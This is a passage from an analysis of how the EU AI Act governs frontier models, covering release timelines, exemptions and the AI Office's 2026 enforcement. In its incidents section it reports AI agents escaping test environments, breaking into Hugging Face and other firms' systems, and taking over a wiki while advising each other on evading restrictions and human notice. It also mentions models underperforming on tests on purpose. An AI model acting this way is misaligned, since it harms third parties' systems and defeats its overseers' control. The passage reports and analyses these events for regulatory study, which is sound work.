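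The Model Report, which contains the evidence, can arrive after the model is released to the public. If the company uses the extra 15 business days, Samwald and colleagues require the interim report to include only the company's reasons for going ahead and any developments that change the wider risk landscape. The test results can come later, so in the example, the AI Office could spend the first three weeks after release with the company's conclusions and none of the data behind them.

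The best advance information about a model may therefore be in the report on the previous model. Each report must describe how the company intends to develop its model over the next six months, how its future models may differ in capability, and which new safeguards it plans.

All of this assumes that the company has signed the Code. Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A company that hasn't signed must still notify the Commission, but it has no duty to send a safety report by any particular date.

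### What an objection would achieve

At the notification stage, the Commission can formally reject only the provider's argument that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk category, and a rejection does not stop training. A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the provider must wait six months to request a reassessment and must give new reasons.

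An objection from the AI Office to a company's Framework has no legal effect of its own, so a company that disagrees can still release its model on schedule. The company adopts the Framework itself and sends the office a copy. In a compliance dialogue, the office can argue that a risk tier is too lenient or a safeguard too weak, and in the example it would have more than five months before release to do so. A sensible company would listen, since the same office may later judge its conduct.

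The AI Office has one limited power over the Model Report. A company gets extra time to submit the report only if it acts in good faith, so the office can insist that a company it distrusts deliver the test results by release day. But the Code doesn't set aside any time for the office to read them before the model goes on sale.

The only express power to stop a release is the interim order in the Implementing Regulation, which can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". In the example, the European Commission might use the order if a whistleblower reported in August that the company had skipped its tests for cyberattacks. It could not use the order just to gain time to think, because the order requires an urgent danger and signs of a breach. The Commission could also use it only if its powers cover unreleased models, which is disputed.

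### Can the Commission evaluate a model before release?

The AI Act does not clearly allow the Commission to evaluate models before release. Stan (2026) wrote that it can, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, a news report from the day after the powers took effect.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a "general-purpose AI model" and does not mention release. But the definition of that term in Article 3(63), quoted by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a literal reading, the company's model is not a general-purpose AI model until 1 September, so the AI Office has nothing to evaluate before then. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, takes this view and also cites Article 2(8), which excludes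 research and development before market placement from the Act's scope.

Other parts of the Act make little sense on that reading. Article 52 requires notification of a model that has not finished training, and Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes that providers must do their own evaluation before first placing a model on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run, and the duties apply from then on. It would be odd for providers to have duties during training if nobody could check compliance until release.

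The two sets of provisions fit together on an odd but possible reading, in which the duties cover development but the Commission checks compliance only afterwards. A company that skipped its tests in May would then break the law on 1 September, when it released an untested model. Tax law treats a year's bookkeeping in roughly this way. But this reading cannot explain the notification duty, which plainly takes effect before release.

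Article 93 does not settle whether the AI Office can act before release. A model must already be on the market to be withdrawn or recalled, but restricting its "making available on the market" does not require prior release. The Implementing Regulation's word "preventing" also most naturally describes action on an unreleased model. Uuk seems to have read the draft that way, since the feedback asked the Commission to confirm that interim orders also cover models already in use. But an implementing regulation cannot widen the Act, so if an unreleased model falls outside the Act's definition, the interim power does not cover it either.

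The Commission has hinted that it takes a broad view of its powers. In spring 2026 the American developer Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model it warned could help hackers. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that the Commission met the company several times without getting access. A spokesperson said that once the powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, model access". This is limited evidence of a broad view, because if even a few customers in the EU could use Mythos, Anthropic had arguably placed it on the market, and the Commission would not need any power over unreleased models.

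Stan's sentence therefore overstates what is settled law. The Commission can evaluate a model once it is on the EU market, and it has an arguable but untested basis for doing so earlier. A company could give access voluntarily, but if it refused in the weeks before a launch, the Commission would have to either wait for the release or defend the broad reading of the Act in court. It is also disputed whether the Act covers models that a company never intends to release. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may.

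### Medicines and high-risk systems

Under EU law, a company can start selling an AI model without any action by the AI Office, but it cannot sell a new medicine until a public authority has authorised it. The company must first show, usually with clinical trials, that the medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. For most innovative medicines, the European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to assess the application, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. The Commission then decides whether to authorise the medicine.

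Medicines are easier to approve than general-purpose AI models in one respect, because the applicant names the disease, the dose and the patients, and the trial measures the drug's effect on those patients. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to test, and a customer can give it new tools the day after an assessment ends.

The Act's own rules for high-risk systems fall somewhere in between. Once they apply, a provider of software that ranks job applicants will have to check the product against the Act's requirements before selling it, a step called a "conformity assessment". It must then sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking, the label found on toys and electrical goods in the EU. For most sensitive uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself and doesn't need outside approval. An outside body takes part mainly for some biometric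 systems and for products such as medical devices that often need an outside check anyway.

Even when providers assess their own systems, authorities can enforce the paperwork requirements. Under Article 83 of the Act, a missing declaration of conformity or CE marking is a breach in itself. If the provider does not correct it, the national authority must restrict the system or remove it from the market, without having to prove that the system is dangerous. Models have no certificate or marking, so the Commission usually has to dispute the quality of a company's risk assessment, which is harder. A recruitment tool will therefore need paperwork before sale that the far more capable model underneath it does not. The practical difference is smaller than it seems, though, because in both cases the company mostly assesses its own compliance.

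### Arguments for and against a licence

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future models, and that developers should have to show that their plans are safe. Bengio later helped chair the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, which could not introduce a licensing requirement because the Act does not contain one.

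In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a US Senate committee that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability. But two years later he told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

The main argument for requiring approval before release is that some harms cannot be undone. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and three days later a researcher finds that the model gives reliable help with making a pathogen more contagious. By then thousands of people have copies, and no fine or recall can get them back. Checks after release work well for a faulty toaster, because a recall after the first few fires prevents the rest, but they work badly if the first accident is the catastrophe. In feedback supporting interim orders, Uuk similarly argues that failures in a model can spread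 quickly to the businesses and users that depend on it, but does not call for a licence.

Opponents of licensing can reply that most leading models run on their developers' own servers, where a company can switch off a dangerous feature within hours. This can limit misuse that builds up slowly, but it does little against a single serious attack or stolen weights. Opponents can also say that a European licence would not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing weights that anyone in Europe can download. The same limit applies to almost every rule in the Act, and a licence would still bind the companies that want European customers.

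The first objection to requiring approval before release is that tests may not detect a model that underperforms on purpose. Uuk adds that a thorough evaluation takes time and that current industry practice falls short of what the most capable models need before release. An official who approved a model on such evidence might mainly give its customers false confidence. Supporters of licensing answer that the company relies on the same imperfect tests when it decides to release, and has a financial interest in the result. That seems right, and poor tests are a reason for caution whoever decides, but they also limit how much a second decision-maker would add.

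The other drawback is delay, and how much is worth accepting depends on how often the tests would catch a dangerous model. Suppose one release in 200 has a hidden flaw that would cause €100 billion of harm. If the tests find one such flaw in five, requiring approval prevents €100 million of harm per release on average (1/200 × 1/5 × €100 billion). If they find four in five, it prevents €400 million. For a company that earns €11 million a day in the EU, a month's delay would hold up about €330 million of sales, though only part of that would be lost permanently. On these numbers, a licence is clearly worthwhile if the tests are good but doubtful if they are poor. These numbers are invented. Nobody has reliable ones, which is a large part of why the two sides cannot settle the matter.

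It is also unclear who would assess models before release. Soares reported that the AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July 2026. Christoph thinks the pool of independent evaluators who could assess frontier models is even smaller. Uuk considered it so small that the feedback proposed letting experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028, regardless of past ties. The usual reply is that governments build expertise once a law requires it. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its budget from company fees, and AI developers could afford similar ones. But building expertise would take years, and requiring a licence before the experts were in place would lead to either approvals without real scrutiny or long delays.

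Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to licensing altogether. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argued that training costs fall so quickly that a licensing authority would have to police more and more developers. They also warned that licences would concentrate the industry in a few companies, so that a flaw in one model would affect far more people. Licensing only models at the current frontier would avoid much of the policing problem, but it would do less to prevent concentration, because established companies can best afford the process.

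The AI Office can act earlier even without a licensing system. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, told Soares that the Office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. The Act already allows the Office to do this for models on the market.

The EU could go further by requiring a waiting period, as it does for large mergers. Companies may not complete such a merger until the Commission has cleared it, but the first review normally takes no more than 25 working days, and the merger may proceed if the Commission misses its deadline. A similar rule could require developers to submit the full Model Report 25 working days before releasing a model. The AI Office would have to read the evidence in time to object, but would not have to certify that the model is safe. Given today's tests, this would probably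 achieve much of what a licence could and be far less burdensome, but it would require a change to the Act.

A waiting period or licence tied to release would not cover what a company does with a model before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed licensing development itself, which could have covered that model.

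## Which frontier AI activity lies outside the Act?

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place such models on the EU market. OpenAI never sold the research model that was involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so it is unclear whether the rules cover it. It is also unclear whether they cover models that a developer only tests, uses itself or shares with a few chosen partners. Other models fall outside the strictest rules because of their buyers, size or age.

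### Research and testing before release

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) contains a matching exception. A company that spends six months training and testing a new chatbot can rely on both.

Article 2(6) excludes a system or model from the Act if its makers "specifically developed" it, and use it, for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university team that builds a small model only to study how neural networks store facts could rely on this exclusion, even after the team starts using the model.

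In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, Pistillo (2025) reads Article 2(6) narrowly, taking the word "sole" to exclude any model with a further purpose from the exemption. The preamble also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the product is in use. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. Under REACH, research is scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while work on scaling up production is product research. By analogy, training a deliberately deceptive model to study deception would be scientific research, but finding a way to use the company's chips more efficiently would not.

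Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific, and EU data protection law counts even privately funded research and technological development as scientific research. A developer could cite both to support a wider exemption. It would still struggle to meet the exemption's "specifically" and "sole" requirements, because a general-purpose model can by definition do many things, and few companies would pay for a frontier model with only one purpose.

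Article 2(8) is much wider, covering almost everything a company does to a model before release, however large or dangerous the model is. Its main exception is "testing in real world conditions". *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, which deals with medical AI, warns that the line between laboratory research and real-world use is blurred. A developer might exploit this by deploying a system abroad or feeding live data into a simulation.

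An accidental escape like the Hugging Face break-in hardly counts as real-world testing, though. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

### Does the exemption cover models that escape?

In summer 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems, and the Commission has asked both companies for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces what lawyers and officials told Euronews.

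Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell said lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

Zhang Ying takes a similar but more cautious view in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese commentary on unreleased models. Zhang argues that the Act's definitions of a general-purpose model, a provider and placing on the market all depend on release, so the duties in Chapter V apply only to released models. That would exclude OpenAI's research model, although Zhang accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

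The text supports fairly well the view that Article 55 imposes no duties on activities that Article 2(8) excludes. Article 2 sets the scope of the whole Act, so it is hard to see how Article 55 could extend it. The preamble also says that providers' duties should apply "once" their models are on the market. But the notification duty in Article 52 and the mention of development in Article 55 count against this view.

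An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

This may be a sensible enforcement policy, but it has little basis in the Act's text. Under Article 3, a company makes a model available by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and if a model escapes against the company's wishes, the company has not supplied it. An effect on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, not a test of whether the Act applies. The virus comparison also slightly supports the opposite view, because the EU regulates laboratories that handle genetically modified microbes under a separate containment law, not under its rules on selling medicines.

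A broader argument relies on the provider's duty to assess and mitigate risk. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the Commission as saying that this duty applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model". Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission already seems to be acting on this view. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that its first information requests cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

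The Code also supports this argument because it requires its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to assess risks during development, although a voluntary code cannot expand what the law covers.

The Commission could avoid a direct clash with Article 2(8) by fining a company for an inadequate risk assessment of a model that the Act covers, using a dangerous test as evidence rather than as the offence itself. This could work for a model that the company later releases. The case is much weaker for a model that the company never releases, because Article 3 defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. OpenAI sells other models, but that does not obviously make it the provider of an unreleased one.

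The Commission's best argument may be that the model was already on sale. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* quotes the Commission's guidelines, which treat everything the original developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, "whether before or after" release. Suppose a company trains a base model in January and sells a chatbot built on it in June. In July it trains the same base further to make a hacking agent for internal tests. Under the guidelines, the agent is a later version of a model already on the market, even if the company's engineers consider it new, so the research exemption ended in June. The argument would not work if the agent came from a new main training run.

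It can also backfire. If the company first released the base model before August 2025, the agent would probably share the model's grace period, and the Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2027.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on what the AI Office may do about a model that a company is still testing, and described the Act as product legislation. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, believes that the Commission has the necessary powers. But the strongest powers he listed are to restrict or recall models "placed on the EU market", and the dispute is over whether these models were on the market.

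If a fine reached the EU courts, the judges would first need to know which training run each model came from, whether anyone in the EU already used a version of it, and whether the company used it for anything besides testing. They would then have to decide whether Article 2(8) limits Article 55 or the mention of development in Article 55 prevails, and whether a company can be the provider of a model that it never releases.

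EU judges consider a law's purpose and context as well as its wording, and they usually read exceptions narrowly, which helps the Commission. The companies would answer that nobody should be fined under a rule whose scope was unclear. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) gives them some support, noting that the AI Office was expected to clarify how the duties apply during development but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation.

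The Commission would probably win a case about a version of a model already on sale, and would have a reasonable chance of winning one about a model that the company later released. It would probably lose a case about a separate research model, unless the company's own use of that model counted as placing it on the market.

Even a win might change little. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut the model down and is using another. Pandit wants regulators to spell out which safeguards they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until the provider fixes the problem.

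### Internal deployment

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before the public had access. Pistillo's commentary also cites a METR estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. The most worrying internal use is probably building the next generation of models, since capabilities could then grow quickly without anyone outside the company seeing it.

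The Act does not explicitly mention internal deployment. Pistillo's most persuasive argument that the Act covers it relies on recital 97, which is part of the preamble. Under that recital, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if its provider builds it into the provider's own AI system and puts that system into service. Article 3 defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union".

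Suppose an American developer gives engineers in its Dublin office an internal coding agent. The agent is an AI system because it combines a model with tools, permissions and an interface. The developer has put it into service in the EU, so the model inside it counts as being on the market. If that model is powerful enough, the Act's systemic-risk duties apply. Pistillo argues that most internal use works this way, because a model without tools is of little use to a company.

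Another sentence in recital 97 is a serious obstacle. It says that the duties should not apply if a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission infers from this that a model is on the market if the company uses it in processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

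The outcome would probably vary with the use:

| Internal use of a model | Do the model duties apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants for a Paris office | Probably | It affects the applicants' rights |
| Checking a chatbot's answers before European customers see them | Probably | The service depends on it |
| Writing code for the next model in Dublin | Disputed | The next model is a product, but the company might be able to build it without this help |
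| Writing the same code only in San Francisco | Probably not | Nobody uses the system in the EU |
| Studying deception in a model trained only for that study | Probably not | Article 2(6) probably exempts it |

The coding cases matter most for frontier risk. A company could argue that its engineers wrote software without AI for decades, so the agent is useful but not essential. The Commission could answer that whether the agent is essential depends on how the company makes the product today. That answer gets stronger as the company leaves more of the work to the model.

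Keeping the agent in San Francisco would make the Commission's case much harder. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to foreign AI systems if someone uses their output in the EU, and Pistillo argues that this could cover internal research results shared with European staff. But that provision covers only systems, while the systemic-risk duties apply to models. The Act imposes light duties or none for most AI systems, so covering the agent as a system would achieve little.

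Pistillo also considers a more direct reading, in which "placing on the market" includes supplying a model for use in the provider's own business, but doubts that this fits the natural meaning of the words. The Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules supports this doubt, since it says that a company does not normally place a product on the market by making it for its own use.

Both sides therefore rely heavily on a recital, which can help judges interpret an Article but cannot override it. Bird & Bird notes that the guidelines quote the rule on integrated models without explaining its limits. Internal deployment is probably the largest gap for frontier risk, because it can involve the most capable models.

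California's SB 53 explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use" of their models (quoted in Pistillo), so a developer cannot avoid these duties by keeping a model in-house. Huxiu adds that California has quarterly reporting on these risks and that Illinois requires annual outside audits. But SB 53 relies mainly on companies' own frameworks and reports, limits fines to $1 million per violation and does not let the state take a model off the market. The Commission has far stronger powers, but may not be able to use them on internal models.

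### Restricted release and Mythos Preview

Anthropic initially gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview. A limited release like this can still count as placing a model on the market. Article 3(10) covers supply for payment or free of charge and sets no minimum number of customers, so access for a single bank in Frankfurt could be enough.

The legal status of Mythos Preview therefore depends on where the partners used it. If any of them had access in the EU for their own work, Anthropic had placed the model on the EU market. Anthropic would then have had to meet the duties on systemic risk and, as a signatory of the Code, send the AI Office a Model Report. If only American organisations used the model in the United States, it was not yet on the EU market. The case is harder if an American partner's European staff could log in, but the model would probably count as placed on the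 EU market, since the guidelines include models first made available in the EU through an API or cloud service.

Anthropic could argue that its partners were only testing the model. The *Blue Guide* says that handing over pre-production units for testing or validation does not count as placing them on the market. That might cover a few outside testers who report faults to the developer, but it would not easily cover a partner that uses the model to find and fix flaws in its own software, because that partner is already benefiting from the product.

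In its spring 2026 meetings with Anthropic, the Commission got no access to the model and had no power to demand it. It can now demand access if the Act covers the model. National authorities still cannot, and must rely on the Commission or the developer's goodwill. So although a cautious release reduces the risk of misuse, it can leave European authorities knowing less about a model than they would after an ordinary launch.

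### Models never offered in the EU

Article 2(1)(a) refers to placing general-purpose models on the market "in the Union", so a developer that keeps its model out of the EU has no duties under the Act's rules for models. According to Orrick, the guidelines accept this if the developer clearly excludes distribution in the EU, including through other companies' products.

If another company brings the model into the EU anyway, that company becomes the provider. For example, if a Californian developer forbids European use and a Lisbon firm still builds an app on the model, the Lisbon firm would have to evaluate and document a model it did not train. It probably could not do this well, so the rule mainly discourages such imports.

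The gap matters because a model can harm people in the EU without being on sale there. A gang in another country could use such a model to attack a hospital in Spain, and the AI Office would have no provider to question. For now the gap is fairly small, because most leading developers want European customers. It would grow much larger if several of them withheld their best models from Europe.

### Military and national security uses

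Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that companies or governments supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Because the purpose must be exclusive, the Act still applies if a company sells the same system to an army and to hospitals, or if the police later use a military system for ordinary law enforcement.

The exclusion refers only to AI systems. If a defence ministry builds a targeting tool on a commercial model, the tool is exempt, but the developer keeps its duties for the model. It is less clear what happens if a company trains a general-purpose model solely for a European army. Read literally, the exclusion does not cover the model. But Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security, and a government would surely use this provision to resist a Commission demand for the model's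 weights.

A developer that supplies a special model only to the American armed forces in the United States has not placed it on the EU market. The Act therefore leaves out little activity involving commercial models, but probably nearly all activity involving secret military ones.

### Models below the compute threshold

Distillation makes it easier to build a capable model below the threshold of 10^25 operations, and so to avoid the duties on systemic risk. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on answers produced by a large "teacher" model, and the student acquires some of the teacher's ability with much less computing power.

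For example, suppose the student has 70 billion weights and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

If a teacher model with 500 billion weights generates one trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per weight per token, that adds 10^24 operations. The developer has to count these because the preamble includes the generation of synthetic training data. The total is then 7.3 × 10^24, still below the threshold. The computing power used to train the teacher, perhaps 10^26 operations, apparently does not count towards the student's total. Orrick notes that the guidelines also exclude the computing power used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data.

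The estimates are also imprecise. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a developer whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train could honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 and conclude that it did not have to notify the Commission.

The Commission can designate a smaller model, but it first has to find out that the model is unusually capable, and the provider has no duty to report this. The Act also defines systemic risk relative to the best models of the day. In 2028 a small model might give the same help with a pathogen that only the best models could give in 2026, yet be far less capable than the best models of 2028. The Commission would then have to base the designation on the model's impact, such as its number of users. This gap is therefore likely to grow as smaller models gain dangerous abilities.

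### Open weights changed by others

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, usually with far less than the one third of the original training compute that would make them a provider. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that threshold is 10^25. If someone could remove its safeguards with 10^20 operations, they would use a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) gives a practical reason to doubt this measure. It reports that institutions have quickly made a material difference to the capabilities of open models with fairly small datasets and far less than a third of the original computing power. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could treat a modification that used less computing power as significant if it clearly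 changed the model's capabilities or risk. Even then, as Bird & Bird notes, the new provider's duties would be limited to the modification.

The original developer still has duties for the model it published. If the model is in the systemic-risk category, Article 55 requires the developer to consider risks from its use, which should include how easily others can remove the safeguards. According to Orrick, an open-source licence may also restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. However, a licence will not deter a criminal. Once the weights are public, much of the model's use can fall outside the Act, so the best opportunity to reduce the risk is before release.

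### Models released before August 2025

The grace period for these models ends on 2 August 2027 under Article 111(3). Under the guidelines, the developer's later changes belong to the same model's lifecycle, so the grace period also covers updated versions, as Bird & Bird explains.

Suppose a company released a model in July 2025, trained it much further in 2026 and now sells a far more capable version. As the guidelines are worded, the company would not have to meet the systemic-risk duties for that version until August 2027. A competitor that started a new main training run in September 2025 and released the result in 2026 would have to meet them from the start, even if its model were weaker.

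The requirements for older models are also somewhat lighter. Orrick reports that providers do not have to retrain a model or make it unlearn data if this is not feasible, but they must disclose and justify any missing information. A company that withdraws an older model before August 2027 presumably never has to comply for that model. The gap will close on that date without any change to the law, and it will matter less before then if developers replace older models with ones from new training runs.

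## What has the AI Office done with frontier developers so far?

By 6 December 2026, the AI Office had been in informal talks with the leading developers for about 16 months and had held formal powers over them for four months. The only formal step the Commission had confirmed was sending requests for information. It had not announced formal proceedings, a compulsory evaluation, a restriction on any model or a fine.

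The Commission seldom comments on individual companies, so some of this record comes only from journalists' unnamed sources rather than official statements. The difference matters most when identifying which companies received which requests.

### The year of dialogue

From August 2025, providers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. The AI Office spent that year on technical compliance dialogues, in which, according to the European Commission, it received information from providers and discussed how they could better assess and reduce systemic risks. That information presumably included notifications of new models, along with signatories' Frameworks and Model Reports. In November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

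Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives one of the few outside descriptions of the AI Office's approach in that period. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* calls it "very cooperative".

It is hard to tell whether the dialogues changed what developers do. The Commission's account names no provider and gives no example of a practice that improved. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code. But a company can do this without changing its practices.

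The clearest progress was on access to models. In May 2026, OpenAI offered to open its cybersecurity model to the EU, while the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without discussing access (iTnews, *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*). Anthropic also declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP). It did offer ENISA access to the model, according to Agence Europe. By 10 September, ENISA was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to a timeline of the Commission's actions in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

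The dialogues may only partly explain this. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had said publicly that access would become mandatory in August where necessary, so both companies had a reason to offer it before then. ENISA's testing is also separate from an evaluation by the AI Office, and it seems to depend on the companies' agreement, since nobody has reported a Commission decision compelling it.

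The informal approach worked less well on copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had published only a thin summary of their training data, or none. Some had not answered the Commission's informal questions.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and data. It carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). One model was an unreleased research model. The Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, pointed out that the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue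 that the Act's research exemption covers the whole incident.

On 30 July Anthropic said some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The Commission has since treated this case and the Hugging Face break-in together.

Two older cases came to light in September. In May and June, OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language programming wiki that they were only supposed to read. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that the agents left more than 18,000 posts there, including advice to each other on getting around restrictions and avoiding human notice. Researchers also reported that in May, OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

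The cases differ a good deal in severity. Hugging Face had intruders in the systems that run its service, while on the wiki the agents stole nothing and did no harm that anyone has measured. For a supervisor, though, it matters just as much how each case came out:

| Incident | Who made it public | When the Commission knew |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing whose agent it was; OpenAI named its models on 21 July | Before OpenAI's announcement, according to Commission officials |
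| Three companies, during Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, 30 July | Before Anthropic's announcement, according to the same officials |
| DseWiki, May and June | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | By 7 September; the Commission will not give the date |
| RubyGems, May | Outside researchers, 11 September | Not known |

### Did the EU learn of the break-in from a blog?

The Commission's account contradicts a complaint, attributed to the MEP Brando Benifei, that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog. On 31 July a senior official said that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public", as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act.

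The official's words leave some doubt about timing. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI named its models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. "Public" therefore has to mean OpenAI's announcement, and the Commission may have read about an attack by an unknown AI agent days before it learned whose agent it was.

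Both versions could be true of different institutions. Incident reports go to the AI Office, not to members of Parliament, so Benifei may well have first heard of OpenAI's role from its blog. The Commission had heard earlier, so the complaint is wrong if it means that OpenAI did not inform the regulator until the day it published.

Benifei told Euronews in September that the AI Office should get access to models, evaluate them and require mitigation "rather than rely on corporate self-reporting". This criticism is harder to answer, because a confidential call before the press release is still self-reporting.

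Delay is a bigger concern in the wiki case. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not tell Fortune (2026) or other outlets when. Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew of the incident weeks before the company confirmed it. If, for example, the leadership knew by 15 August and the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, the report was due by 20 August, more than two weeks before the public confirmation.

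The Next Web doubts that any reporting deadline applied, because the agents caused no concrete harm. OpenAI similarly said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), and promised a framework within weeks. These arguments seem too generous to OpenAI. The Code's five-day deadline covers "serious" cyberattacks, and taking over a website that the agents had permission only to read looks like a cyberattack, though whether it was serious is debatable. OpenAI did eventually file a report, which suggests that its lawyers thought a duty to report was at least possible.

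The Commission has not accused the company of reporting late. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. He also told reporters that the Commission had seen "many losses of control recently", according to *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), an AFP story carried by The Star. If the Commission publishes the date of the company's report, others can judge whether the reporting duty worked.

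### Channels for complaints and whistleblowers

On 31 July the European Commission opened channels for people outside a developer's management to report concerns. Downstream providers can complain in any official EU language. The Commission promises them a reference number and tells them if their case falls outside its remit, but it sets no deadline for a decision.

The anonymous whistleblower tool is probably more useful for frontier risk. It is meant for periods like the weeks when OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki but the public did not. An engineer could have told the AI Office then, without waiting for the company. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026).

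Neither channel suits the owner of a hacked website or the Nightingale Collective, the research group that documented the wiki takeover. Excluding outside researchers is odd because they uncovered two of the four incidents.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler.

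Virkkunen described the safety questions to Euractiv that week. The Commission asked how developers protect their models and data centres to stop people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

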